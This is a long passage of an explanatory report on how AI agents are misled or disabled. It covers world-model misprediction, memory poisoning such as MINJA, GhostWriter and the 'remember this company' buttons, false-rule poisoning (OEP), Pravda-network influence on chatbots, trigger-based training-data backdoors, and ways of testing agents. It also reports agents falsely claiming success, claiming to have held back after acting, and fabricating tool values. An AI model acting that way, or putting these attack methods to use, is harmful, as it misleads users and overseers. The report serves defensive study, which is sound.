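Some agents use a separate world model to predict the result of an action before taking it. For example, an agent might run a command on a computer only if the predicted result looks safe. A wrong prediction is then another false tool response. An attacker can cause one without tampering with the world model, by choosing a command whose effects the model is likely to predict incorrectly.

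*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up script that deletes the contents of a folder named in a system setting. The component predicts a harmless clean-up on the assumption that the setting exists, as it would on many development servers. But the setting is missing on the real machine, so the script deletes essential system programs.

The researchers used a free language model to generate 100 short scripts for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They then compared the predictions of two such components, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, with what the scripts really did. The results below are for Qwen-AgentWorld, the more accurate of the two:

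| Difficulty | Correct prediction of the output | Correct prediction of the exit code |
|---|---|---|
| The script depends on outside conditions, such as the network | 5% | 87% |
| The script's result varies from run to run | 31% | 94% |
| The script needs a lot of computing time | 48% | 72% |
| The script contains planted commands | 96% | 100% |

The exit code is the number a program returns to report success or failure. The paper's headline figure, that attackers can induce wrong predictions up to 95% of the time, comes from the first row. This figure counts any mismatch in the output as an error, even one that wouldn't affect the agent's decision. Some of these outputs are also impossible to predict because they depend on facts such as the current time. The experiment tested only predictions, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often agents ran harmful commands.

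The errors leaned in a dangerous direction, since both components tended to predict success and both underestimated running times in 95% of cases. Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts in the timing test, but 21% of them were still running after an hour. A false belief could therefore lead to capability denial if an agent relied on such a prediction and approved a command that ties up its machine.

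Commands planted in script comments were surprisingly ineffective against Qwen-AgentWorld, though Code World Model predicted the right output for only 55% of those scripts. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that training to simulate programs may teach a component to ignore comments. A component's resistance to planted commands was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its other predictions.

### How a false memory forms

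Many agents save notes and search them in later sessions. A false memory forms when an agent writes down a false statement, retrieves it during a related task, and treats it as something it already knows. This can happen without an attacker. Bronder describes an agent that reads half a discussion, wrongly concludes that a customer has an enterprise plan, and saves the conclusion. Four days later, its memory tool returns the note with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like the result of a lookup.

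Labelling such notes as unverified may not be enough. In Bronder's first experiment, the model gave 15 false answers in 24 trials when the tool result had extra fields, including one that marked the record as unchecked, compared with 14 without them. When the record was correct, the model answered correctly in 3 of 12 trials with the extra fields and 11 of 12 without them. The samples are small, and the format changed in several ways at once. In a separate test, the model had a reliable checking tool, used it in all 144 trials and always answered correctly.

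Attackers can plant false information in an agent's memory in several ways. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and trusts it in unrelated tasks weeks later. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026) reports on GhostWriter, a demonstrated attack that plants false memories to influence later answers and actions.

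An attacker may need only an ordinary user account to plant false memories in an agent. The MINJA attack does this by sending normal-looking queries that get the agent to store false records. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a 98.2% success rate for MINJA, but that figure covers only storing the records. In a later comparison on maths problems, MINJA got its records stored 74.29% of the time and achieved its full goal 68.86% of the time.

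Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts for this purpose from 31 companies. Most were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled instruction to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

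Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot. When an attempt succeeds, the assistant saves a note saying that a company is trustworthy. The attacker's command is then no longer needed, so a filter that looks for commands in later sessions would not flag the note. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

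### Correct experiences that teach a false rule

Some agents also turn past cases into general rules. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) exploits this step with cases whose solutions are correct. The attacker looks for an unusual problem and a method that solves it but rarely works on ordinary problems, then submits the problem and solution as a normal user, with a warning that any other method would lead to disaster. When the agent later reviews its recent cases, it may store a rule to always use that method.

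Suppose the update agent's scanner once raised a false alarm over an urgent fix, and approving it anyway was right. An attacker could submit an accurate account of this and add that waiting would have shut down a hospital. The agent might then store a rule to approve urgent fixes despite an alarm.

With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 59.14% of maths problems, 52.00% of medical questions and 71.93% of tool-use tasks. With GPT-5.4 running in an agent called OpenClaw, accuracy fell from 98.86% to 28.57% on maths and from 93.14% to 69.43% on medical questions. In the tool-use test, the false rule made the agent repeat calls it didn't need. OpenClaw still completed 96.49% of those tasks, but the average number of steps rose from 1.31 to 3.08, which made the agent more expensive to run.

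The attack's success depended mostly on its warning about an invented disaster. On maths problems with GPT-4o, the success rate was only 14.57% when the attacker submitted the problem and its correct solution without the warning. The warning is an unsupported claim that a reviewer could question, so the attack is less "clean" than it first appears. A language model that audited inputs and memories for errors and harmful content reduced the attack's success rate only to 40.29%, but cut that of each of the four rival attacks to below 15%.

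The attack had little effect when most of the cases in a batch the agent reviewed were normal, and it worked best when all of them came from the attacker. An agent that learns from many users at once would therefore be harder to poison than one that reviews each user's cases separately, though a false rule in the shared agent would affect more people.

### How long each attack lasts

Chu classifies attacks by whether they take effect within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions, with a further class for those that lie in the model's training. For the update agent, the difference comes down to what has to happen before the attack stops:

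| Attack | What keeps it going | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the scanner | The attacker keeps sending requests | The scanner responds again |
| A false reply the agent doesn't save | The reply stays in the model's input | The session ends |
| A deceptive tool description | The malicious tool stays on the agent's list | Someone removes the tool |
| A false memory or rule | The agent keeps retrieving it | Someone finds and deletes it, along with any notes based on it |

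Only the flood needs continued effort from the attacker. A false memory keeps working after the attacker has lost all access, and each decision based on it can produce another note that seems to confirm it. The categories can also overlap. An infected file stays installed after the session in which the agent approved it, and an outage can create a false memory if the agent records that the scanner is unreliable and not worth waiting for.

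Suppose the update agent handles ten updates a day and holds them all during a one-day outage. Under the earlier payoffs, the company loses 9 points per update, or 90 points in total. Now suppose a false memory makes the agent approve every update from one vendor without a scan. If that vendor releases one update a week and 10% of its updates are infected, the company loses an average of 20 points a week. By the fifth week, this loss exceeds the loss from the outage, and if nobody finds the false memory for a year, it reaches 1,040 points.

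Researchers have much less evidence about these slow attacks than about quick ones. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks that build up across sessions. Wang and colleagues checked whether their false rules lasted, and the success rate on tool-use tasks was still 72% after 50 further queries. A busy agent might handle that many in a morning, so the test is weak evidence of what happens after weeks of normal use.

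## Influence operations aimed at AI systems

An attacker can influence an agent without access to its document collection, tools or notes. Many agents search the open web, and developers train models on text copied from it, so anyone who publishes enough pages may reach both the agents and the models. An influence operation is a deceptive campaign to shape opinion without revealing who is behind it. Some people who run these campaigns now seem to write partly for AI systems.

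### Two paths from a web page to a model

A claim that an attacker publishes on a web page can reach a model in two ways. In the first, the model searches the web before answering and reads the page. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) points out that this works without tampering with the model. In the second, a crawler copies the page into an archive, and a model learns the claim when a developer trains it on that archive.

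Dates often show whether an AI system picked up a falsehood in training or through search. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the falsehoods. Thirteen days is very little time to train and release a new model, so the tools almost certainly found the story through search.

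For an older claim, a tester can ask the same question with search turned off. If the false answer disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the model either learned it in training or made it up. A citation is good evidence that the model retrieved a page, but a missing citation is only weak evidence that it didn't. The Global Disinformation Index, which studies online disinformation, found in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

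The training path is harder to confirm because few developers publish their training data. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive contains pages from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, and that there are further signs that models were trained on them. A page's presence in the archive shows that developers could have used it, but not that it passed their filters or changed any model's answers.

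The two paths also need different remedies. A company can block a website from its agent's search tool the same day, but it can't remove a belief that its supplier's model learned in training.

### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

Most of the debate over such campaigns concerns the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes hundreds of news aggregators that rely heavily on machine translation and have targeted more than 80 countries and regions. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives a lower count, 150 sites, and notes that they republish material from Russian state media and other sources instead of writing their own.

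NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, brought the network to wide attention. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%. These percentages match 151, 217 and 82 out of 450 answers, which would be three per story from each chatbot. Excluding the non-responses, the drift rate is 151 out of 368, or 41%.

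Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the network deliberately targets AI systems, a tactic often called "grooming". They cite a talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The sites also have few human readers, and The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

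Neither point settles the question of intent. Propagandists have a reason to exaggerate their influence to officials who might fund them. DFRLab also says the network has been spreading pro-Kremlin content since 2014, years before chatbots with web search existed, so AI can't have been its original audience. Nevertheless, DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is now meant to shape models' answers.

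Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test a few weeks later and got a very different result:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten | Four (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) |
| Material | 15 false stories | 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard |
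| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted against a chatbot | Repeating the false story | Confirming the false claim |
| Share of answers | 33.55% | 5% |

### What could explain the gap

The topics probably don't explain much of it. Alyukov and colleagues used the five NewsGuard questions, five others that were just as obscure, and only three about well-known claims.

The wording of the prompt may matter more. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain itself and list its sources, which may have encouraged it to check. They object that NewsGuard used prompts designed to get around safety filters and didn't publish the full set. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, measured the effect of wording. Four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in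 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions, and 24% of answers when the user demanded material supporting a fixed view. These citations don't show that the chatbots believed the sources.

The choice of chatbots alone can't easily explain the difference. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested included versions of the four in the later study. If those four had repeated only 5% of the false stories, the other six would have had to repeat about 53% to produce NewsGuard's average.

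Differences in scoring may also explain the gap. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own data, chatbots confirmed a false claim in 21 answers and cited a Pravda site in 34, with four answers in both groups. A stricter rule that counted all 51 as failures would raise their rate from 5% to 12%, still far below NewsGuard's 33%.

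Publicity may also have helped the chatbots in the second test, though neither study tested this. By late April, search tools could find recent news coverage of NewsGuard's report that debunked the network's stories.

The second study also used only 13 questions, asking each one 32 times across the chatbots to get 416 answers. Three of the four chatbots rarely changed their answer when asked again, so one more badly handled question could have added up to 7.7 percentage points to the share of false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. The gap is most likely due to a combination of wording and scoring, but nobody can tell how much each contributed without NewsGuard's prompts.

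### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the false answers to data voids, topics on which few reliable sources exist. A model that searches for such a topic has to use whatever it finds. In their test, the chatbots never cited Pravda in 96 answers to the three well-known questions. They cited it in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers to the other obscure questions. Copilot produced 28 of these 34 citations, so the finding applies more to Copilot than to chatbots in general.

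The researchers see this pattern as evidence against grooming, because successful grooming should affect answers on all kinds of topics. This inference is weaker than the finding itself, because a search tool ranks pages against one another. A large volume of propaganda would therefore surface first wherever it had the least competition, whether or not anyone had designed it for AI. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but argue that Pravda translates everything in bulk and doesn't concentrate on neglected topics. But a network that publishes millions of articles may fill many voids without targeting them.

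The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Three months after the NewsGuard report, its co-author Sadeghi (2025) wrote in *AI and Data Voids* about propaganda that exploits gaps in online information. The camps still differ mainly on intent and scale. ISD concluded that outsiders have too little data to judge whether grooming is widespread. Intent matters less to someone defending an agent, since a false page in a data void misleads the agent whether or not it was meant to.

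The same investigation suggests that blocking Pravda alone would achieve little. Of 300 answers in five languages, 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Most of the others led to state media and sites tied to Russian intelligence or other influence operations.

Pravda's articles can also reach a model through respectable websites. DFRLab describes Wikipedia articles that link to the network, and ISD found hundreds of English-language websites that also link to it, from mainstream news outlets to fringe blogs. Down (2025) reported in The Guardian that more than 80% of the citations ISD analysed treated the network as credible. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* explains that even a page that refutes an article can help it, because search engines treat the link as a sign of trust. An agent restricted to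 approved websites could therefore still pick up a Pravda claim from one of them.

### What audits found in 2026

The 2025 figures describe chatbots that have since been replaced. Three audits from 2026 give a more current picture:

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July | Recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran | 180 from six chatbots | About three-quarters debunked the story |
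| Demos, July | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | 3,000 from five models | 52% rejected the claim, and 16.6% served the organisation's aims |
| GDI, October | Contested or false claims in known data voids | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked chatbots two questions about each of 15 stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. To count as a debunking, an answer had to be correct from the start, analyse the premise or sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR counted partly correct answers as failures. Chatbots seem to have improved considerably since NewsGuard's 2025 test, in which they debunked 48% of the stories, though the questions and the set of chatbots also changed. Ordinary search results left false stories unchallenged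 more often than the chatbots did, and AI summaries on search pages did worse than either.

Demos, a British think tank, chose 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Mini cited the group's article as evidence for one of these claims, that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. A further 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

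The models tested for the Demos report included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which were neither large nor new, although Miller, who co-wrote the report, calls the tested models "frontier". OpenAI replied that it had retired its model and had offered it only to developers. Mistral replied that the raw model lacks safeguards that its finished product has. The results may therefore apply more to agents that companies build on cheap, older models than to the main consumer chatbots.

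The Demos team also found that 98% of the group's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and that its content reached answers through 437 different links. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that the models sometimes answer leading questions about invented stories as if the stories were true, but rejects the inference that Russia deliberately rigged the sites for AI. Open access for crawlers is weak evidence of intent, since an ordinary publisher looking for search traffic might choose the same setting. The number of links is a problem whatever the motive, because an agent that counts links would mistake one source for wide agreement.

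GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true in 28% of answers and flagged or contradicted it in 60%. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 20%. Across all answers, Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%.

GDI asked Claude and Mistral whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different replies to the same question, ranging from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

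The audits are compatible because NPR asked about news stories that fact-checkers had examined, while GDI looked for topics nobody had examined. NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, that found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were common and reliable ones were scarce. So a model that does well on famous falsehoods may still do badly on obscure ones, and a defender should test models on the kind of question their own agent asks.

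### Fake institutes and websites built for chatbots

An influence operation can use AI without trying to influence it. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

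OpenAI's evidence shows a campaign aimed at people, and most of the campaign's posts got few views. OpenAI reports no attempt to place this material in chatbots' answers or training data, and no case of a chatbot repeating it. A convincing fake institute could also fool a search tool, but OpenAI found no case of this.

*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a clearer case from the same month, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which posed as an American think tank. A marketing firm employed by Israel's government set up the institute, which published over 100 reports without named authors in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

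One person can have a large effect on chatbots' answers without a government's help. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a US election website meant to influence those answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. These figures measure citations, and a cited page can be accurate, but they show how quickly one new site can become a main source on a subject.

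Companies sell the same techniques to advertisers under the name "generative engine optimisation". They write and arrange web content so that AI systems retrieve and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 firms in this business. The Demos researchers warn that these methods would be easy to use on behalf of hostile states, though they don't accuse the firms of doing so.

### Poisoned training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge and largely unchecked collection. In post-training, developers use smaller, more closely controlled datasets to teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks on pre-training survive post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on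 100 billion tokens, with separate models for each attack goal.

The denial attack added imitation chats to the training data in which the user's message contained a trigger (a chosen string of characters) and the assistant replied with random characters. When these chats made up 0.1% of the training data, the models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. On prompts without the trigger, they behaved like unpoisoned models, so ordinary testing would probably miss the attack.

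The belief attack used imitation chats that always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as two makes of printer, and fifty were between facts, such as the lengths of two rivers. In the factual comparisons, the chats always favoured the wrong answer. When the same comparisons were reworded, poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did.

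Belief manipulation and capability denial both survived post-training when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. The researchers tested lower rates only for denial, which still worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens out of 100 billion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether denial needs less poisoned data than belief manipulation.

The attacks also require the model to learn different things. A rare trigger has no other meaning, so the model has to learn only one new association, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. A false claim about two rivers competes with every accurate page about them. The 0.1% also covered all 100 comparisons, so an equal split would have given each belief 0.001%, the rate at which denial still worked.

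A denial attack counted as successful if the model's output was gibberish, while a belief attack required a smaller change: the model had only to give the false answer a higher probability than the true one. A denial attack has no effect until someone puts its trigger in the model's input, but a changed belief affects every user who asks about the subject.

An attacker could plausibly control 0.1% of a training set. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who timed Wikipedia edits carefully could get them into 6.5% of its archived English text, and calculate that this could amount to 0.27% of one open training set. They expect filters to have more trouble with false beliefs than with denial, because the random characters used for denial are easier to spot than a plain English sentence about printers. The belief attack may therefore be easier to get into a real training set,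 even if it needs more text.

The number of poisoned documents may also matter more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on far more clean text. Their main pre-training experiments again tested capability denial, using a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. The result may not carry over to beliefs about well-known facts, because a larger training set contains more accurate pages to compete with the false ones. An obscure subject might have only a handful of accurate pages at any scale, so such data voids could matter in training as well as in search.

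All of these models are small by current standards, and the 2024 models were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full versions. The experiments show that the effects of poisoning can survive post-training, but they don't reliably establish how much poisoned data an attack on a current frontier model would need.

### When the reader is an agent

The audits above scored text written for people, and none tested an agent that goes on to act. Some differences between the two cases are still predictable from how agents work.

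When NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI presented the false story as reported fact, then noted in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A patient reader would find that warning, but an agent that needs a yes or no for its next step may save only the first sentence. Even if the the warning is kept, the update agent has to turn "according to one source, unconfirmed" into either approve or hold, and someone has to decide in advance which.

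Agents are also likely to ask questions that fall into data voids, such as whether a driver released that day is safe. An attacker who publishes ten pages about the new version has little competition, much as Kremlin-aligned sites did on Volnoye.

An agent may also ask many more questions than a person. If each answer in a data void has a 5% chance of confirming a falsehood, and the errors are independent, an agent that asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one false answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), which it may save as a note. A person who doubted Mistral's reply about Volnoye could ask again and notice that the answer had changed, but an agent that asks only once would not see the change. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert quoted by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again because the second answer is usually better. A developer could build that step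 into an agent, though it would use extra tokens on every question.

Warnings designed for people may not reach an agent. ISD offers a browser extension that adds a warning label and a colour change to Pravda sites, but it doesn't affect software that downloads the page's text. Written warnings on the page aren't reliable either. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets, and three supplied full summaries, sometimes after reading pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The chatbots weren't necessarily deceived, since the users had asked for that material.

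A company can instead block known propaganda sites in the agent's search tool. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without blocking and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Blocking doesn't add reliable sources to the search results, and the model may find the same claim on a site that isn't on the list.

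A campaign can also stop an agent from acting without convincing it of a false claim. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claims presented them as one side of "conflicting reports". A person can live with that uncertainty, but an update agent that must hold whenever sources conflict would delay a genuine security fix for as long as the attacker kept publishing false pages, which is a form of capability denial.

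## Testing an agent against both goals

A company can test how its agent handles false pages, forged replies and outages by attacking a copy of it. Experiments on belief manipulation and capability denial usually differ in tasks and scoring, so it is hard to tell which goal an attacker would reach more easily. A fair comparison needs the same tasks and scoring for both.

### A common procedure

Suppose the company has 100 past updates and knows which were infected. Testers first run the agent on all of them with no attack. This baseline shows which updates the agent already gets wrong, so testers don't later blame those mistakes on an attacker. Each update needs several of these runs, because a model's answers can change even when nothing relevant has changed, as one model's did after harmless rewording in the one-relation experiments.

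Testers then attack one channel at a time, once to mislead the agent and once to disable it:

| Channel | Attack to mislead | Attack to disable |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and forum posts | A notice falsely vouches for an infected file | A notice falsely announces a legal hold on all updates |
| Scanner | The scanner returns a forged "clean" | The scanner returns an error, an empty reply or nothing |
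| Memory | A false note exempts one vendor from scanning | A false note requires ten repeat scans before any verdict |

Testers can try combined attacks after testing each channel alone. A forged notice and a forged scan that agree may succeed together even if each would fail alone, but a tester who starts with both won't know which channel to fix.

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tested eight agent frameworks (the software that runs the loop around a model) with the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the same 91 research questions. Across 14 kinds of attack, the average rate of security failures ranged from 29% with LangGraph to 51% with AutoGPT. A wrong answer counted as a security failure only if the run's log showed that the attacker's content had caused it.

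They also loosened one setting at a time, such as the number of retries or the range of tools. This raised the success of denial-of-wallet attacks from 58% to 81% but changed the success of retrieval poisoning by less than 10 percentage points. Turning off persistent memory cut failures from retrieval poisoning by up to 35%. Tighter budgets therefore seem to help much more against denial than against false beliefs.

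Across all frameworks, denial-of-wallet attacks succeeded 62% of the time and retrieval poisoning 47%. The two attacks break different rules, and successful attacks can do very different amounts of damage, so the higher success rate doesn't mean denial is the bigger danger.

The test set should also include cases where stopping is right. Otherwise, an agent that ignores every warning would get a perfect score on a test with only false warnings. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for this purpose. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a conflict between two records.

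A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

An attack can also fail because the agent never saw it. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings in 63 of the AgentAbstain tasks, each with a unique marker. Xiao then replayed the steps in which an agent would read the files, to check whether the marker appeared in a tool's reply. The marker appeared in only 51 tasks, because the simulated software discarded the planted text in the other 12. If Xiao had counted those 12 as successful defences, every model would have looked safer than it was.

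### Recording four outcomes

Every run goes into one of four categories. In a correct run, the agent approves a good update or holds an infected one. In a wrong run, it approves an infected update or holds a good one. In an abstention, it reports that it can't tell and refers the update to a person. "No response" covers crashes, timeouts and runs that use up their budget without a verdict.

Telling whether an agent abstained properly requires checking both its actions and its final message. In the AgentAbstain tasks where stopping was right, the 17 models explicitly refused or asked for clarification in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong, so a tester who looked only at actions would count these runs as proper abstentions. They went ahead in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back,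 and a tester who read only the final messages would count these as abstentions too.

Final messages are also poor evidence that a task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents falsely reported success in 45% to 48% of their failures in some parts of the tau2-bench benchmark, but in only 3% in another part. Language models judged these reports badly. None exceeded an AUC of 0.65 on tau2-bench, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Testers should therefore check the machine to see whether the infected file is installed.

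Outages need more than one test, because a tool can fail without reporting an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They called an answer dishonest if the model stated a value the reply didn't support, or refused and gave a false reason. The results below cover 688 questions that a working tool could have answered:

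| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0.0% |
| A reply cut off before the value, marked "ok" | 3.5% |
| An empty result, marked "ok" | 8.1% |
| A reply without the necessary field, marked "ok" | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value, marked "ok" | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters, marked "ok" | 23.3% |
| A blacked-out value, marked "ok" | 45.3% |

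A tester who simulated outages only with error messages would conclude that this model always handles them honestly. The update agent's scanner should therefore fail in several ways during the test, including some where it still reports no problems.

Sethi and colleagues also told the model to declare, before answering, whether the tool had returned a usable value. This cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%, and testers can count the declarations with software. The instruction also changes how the agent behaves, so the results apply only if the company uses the same instruction in normal operation.

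### Why uptime misleads

Companies often monitor how many queries an agent answers. Suppose two agents each receive 100 queries during an attack:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | 54 |
| Wrong | 42 | 6 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| No response | 0 | 0 |
| Share answered | 100% | 60% |
| Drift rate | 42% | 10% |

Agent A answers a larger share of the questions and gets slightly more right. To compare the two agents properly, the company has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. If an abstention has a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer has a penalty of c, agent A's total penalty is 42c and agent B's is 6c + 40. Agent B's total is lower when 42c > 6c + 40, which means c > 40/36, or about 1.1. Agent B is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an abstention.

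Testers should also count wrong approvals and wrong holds separately, because c differs between them. Under the update agent's earlier payoffs, abstaining on a good update gives up 10 points and approving an infected one loses 200, so c is 20 for a wrong approval. Wrongly holding a good update loses the same 10 points as abstaining, so c is 1. If all the wrong answers were wrong holds, agent A's loss would be slightly lower, at 42 against 46.

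OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing.

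As one remedy, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, proposes putting a confidence target in the test instructions. With the penalties above, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of (1 − p)c, which is less than the penalty for abstaining when p > 1 − 1/c. At c = 20, the agent should answer only if it is more than 95% sure. An agent with no information about c can't know whether to risk an answer.

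The drift rate corrects for uptime's main fault, but an agent can keep it low by abstaining. Suppose agent C answers one easy query correctly and abstains on the other 99. Its drift rate is zero. But if an abstention counts as 1 and a wrong answer as c, agent C's total is 99 and agent B's is 6c + 40, so C does worse than B unless a wrong answer is more than about 9.8 times as bad as an abstention.

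An attacker can lower the drift rate as well. If a false warning made agent B abstain on 30 of the 60 queries it had answered, including the six it got wrong, its drift rate would fall from 10% to zero, but it would answer half as many queries. A report that gave only the drift rate would make a successful denial attack look like an improvement. The drift rate also leaves out runs with no response, which may do more harm than abstentions because nobody learns that a verdict is missing.

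### How POTEMKIN tests for false beliefs

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested agents against both goals with POTEMKIN, a proxy that alters each tool's reply before the agent sees it. The replies come from saved copies of the data, so a website that changes between runs can't affect the comparison. The study covers more than 11,000 runs, with a limit of ten tool calls per task. Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false material, so no tested model read its own work.

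In the attack on beliefs, the agent uses search results to judge whether a claim is true. POTEMKIN makes one, three or five of the ten results false. The researchers measured success by drift rate, which leaves out abstentions:

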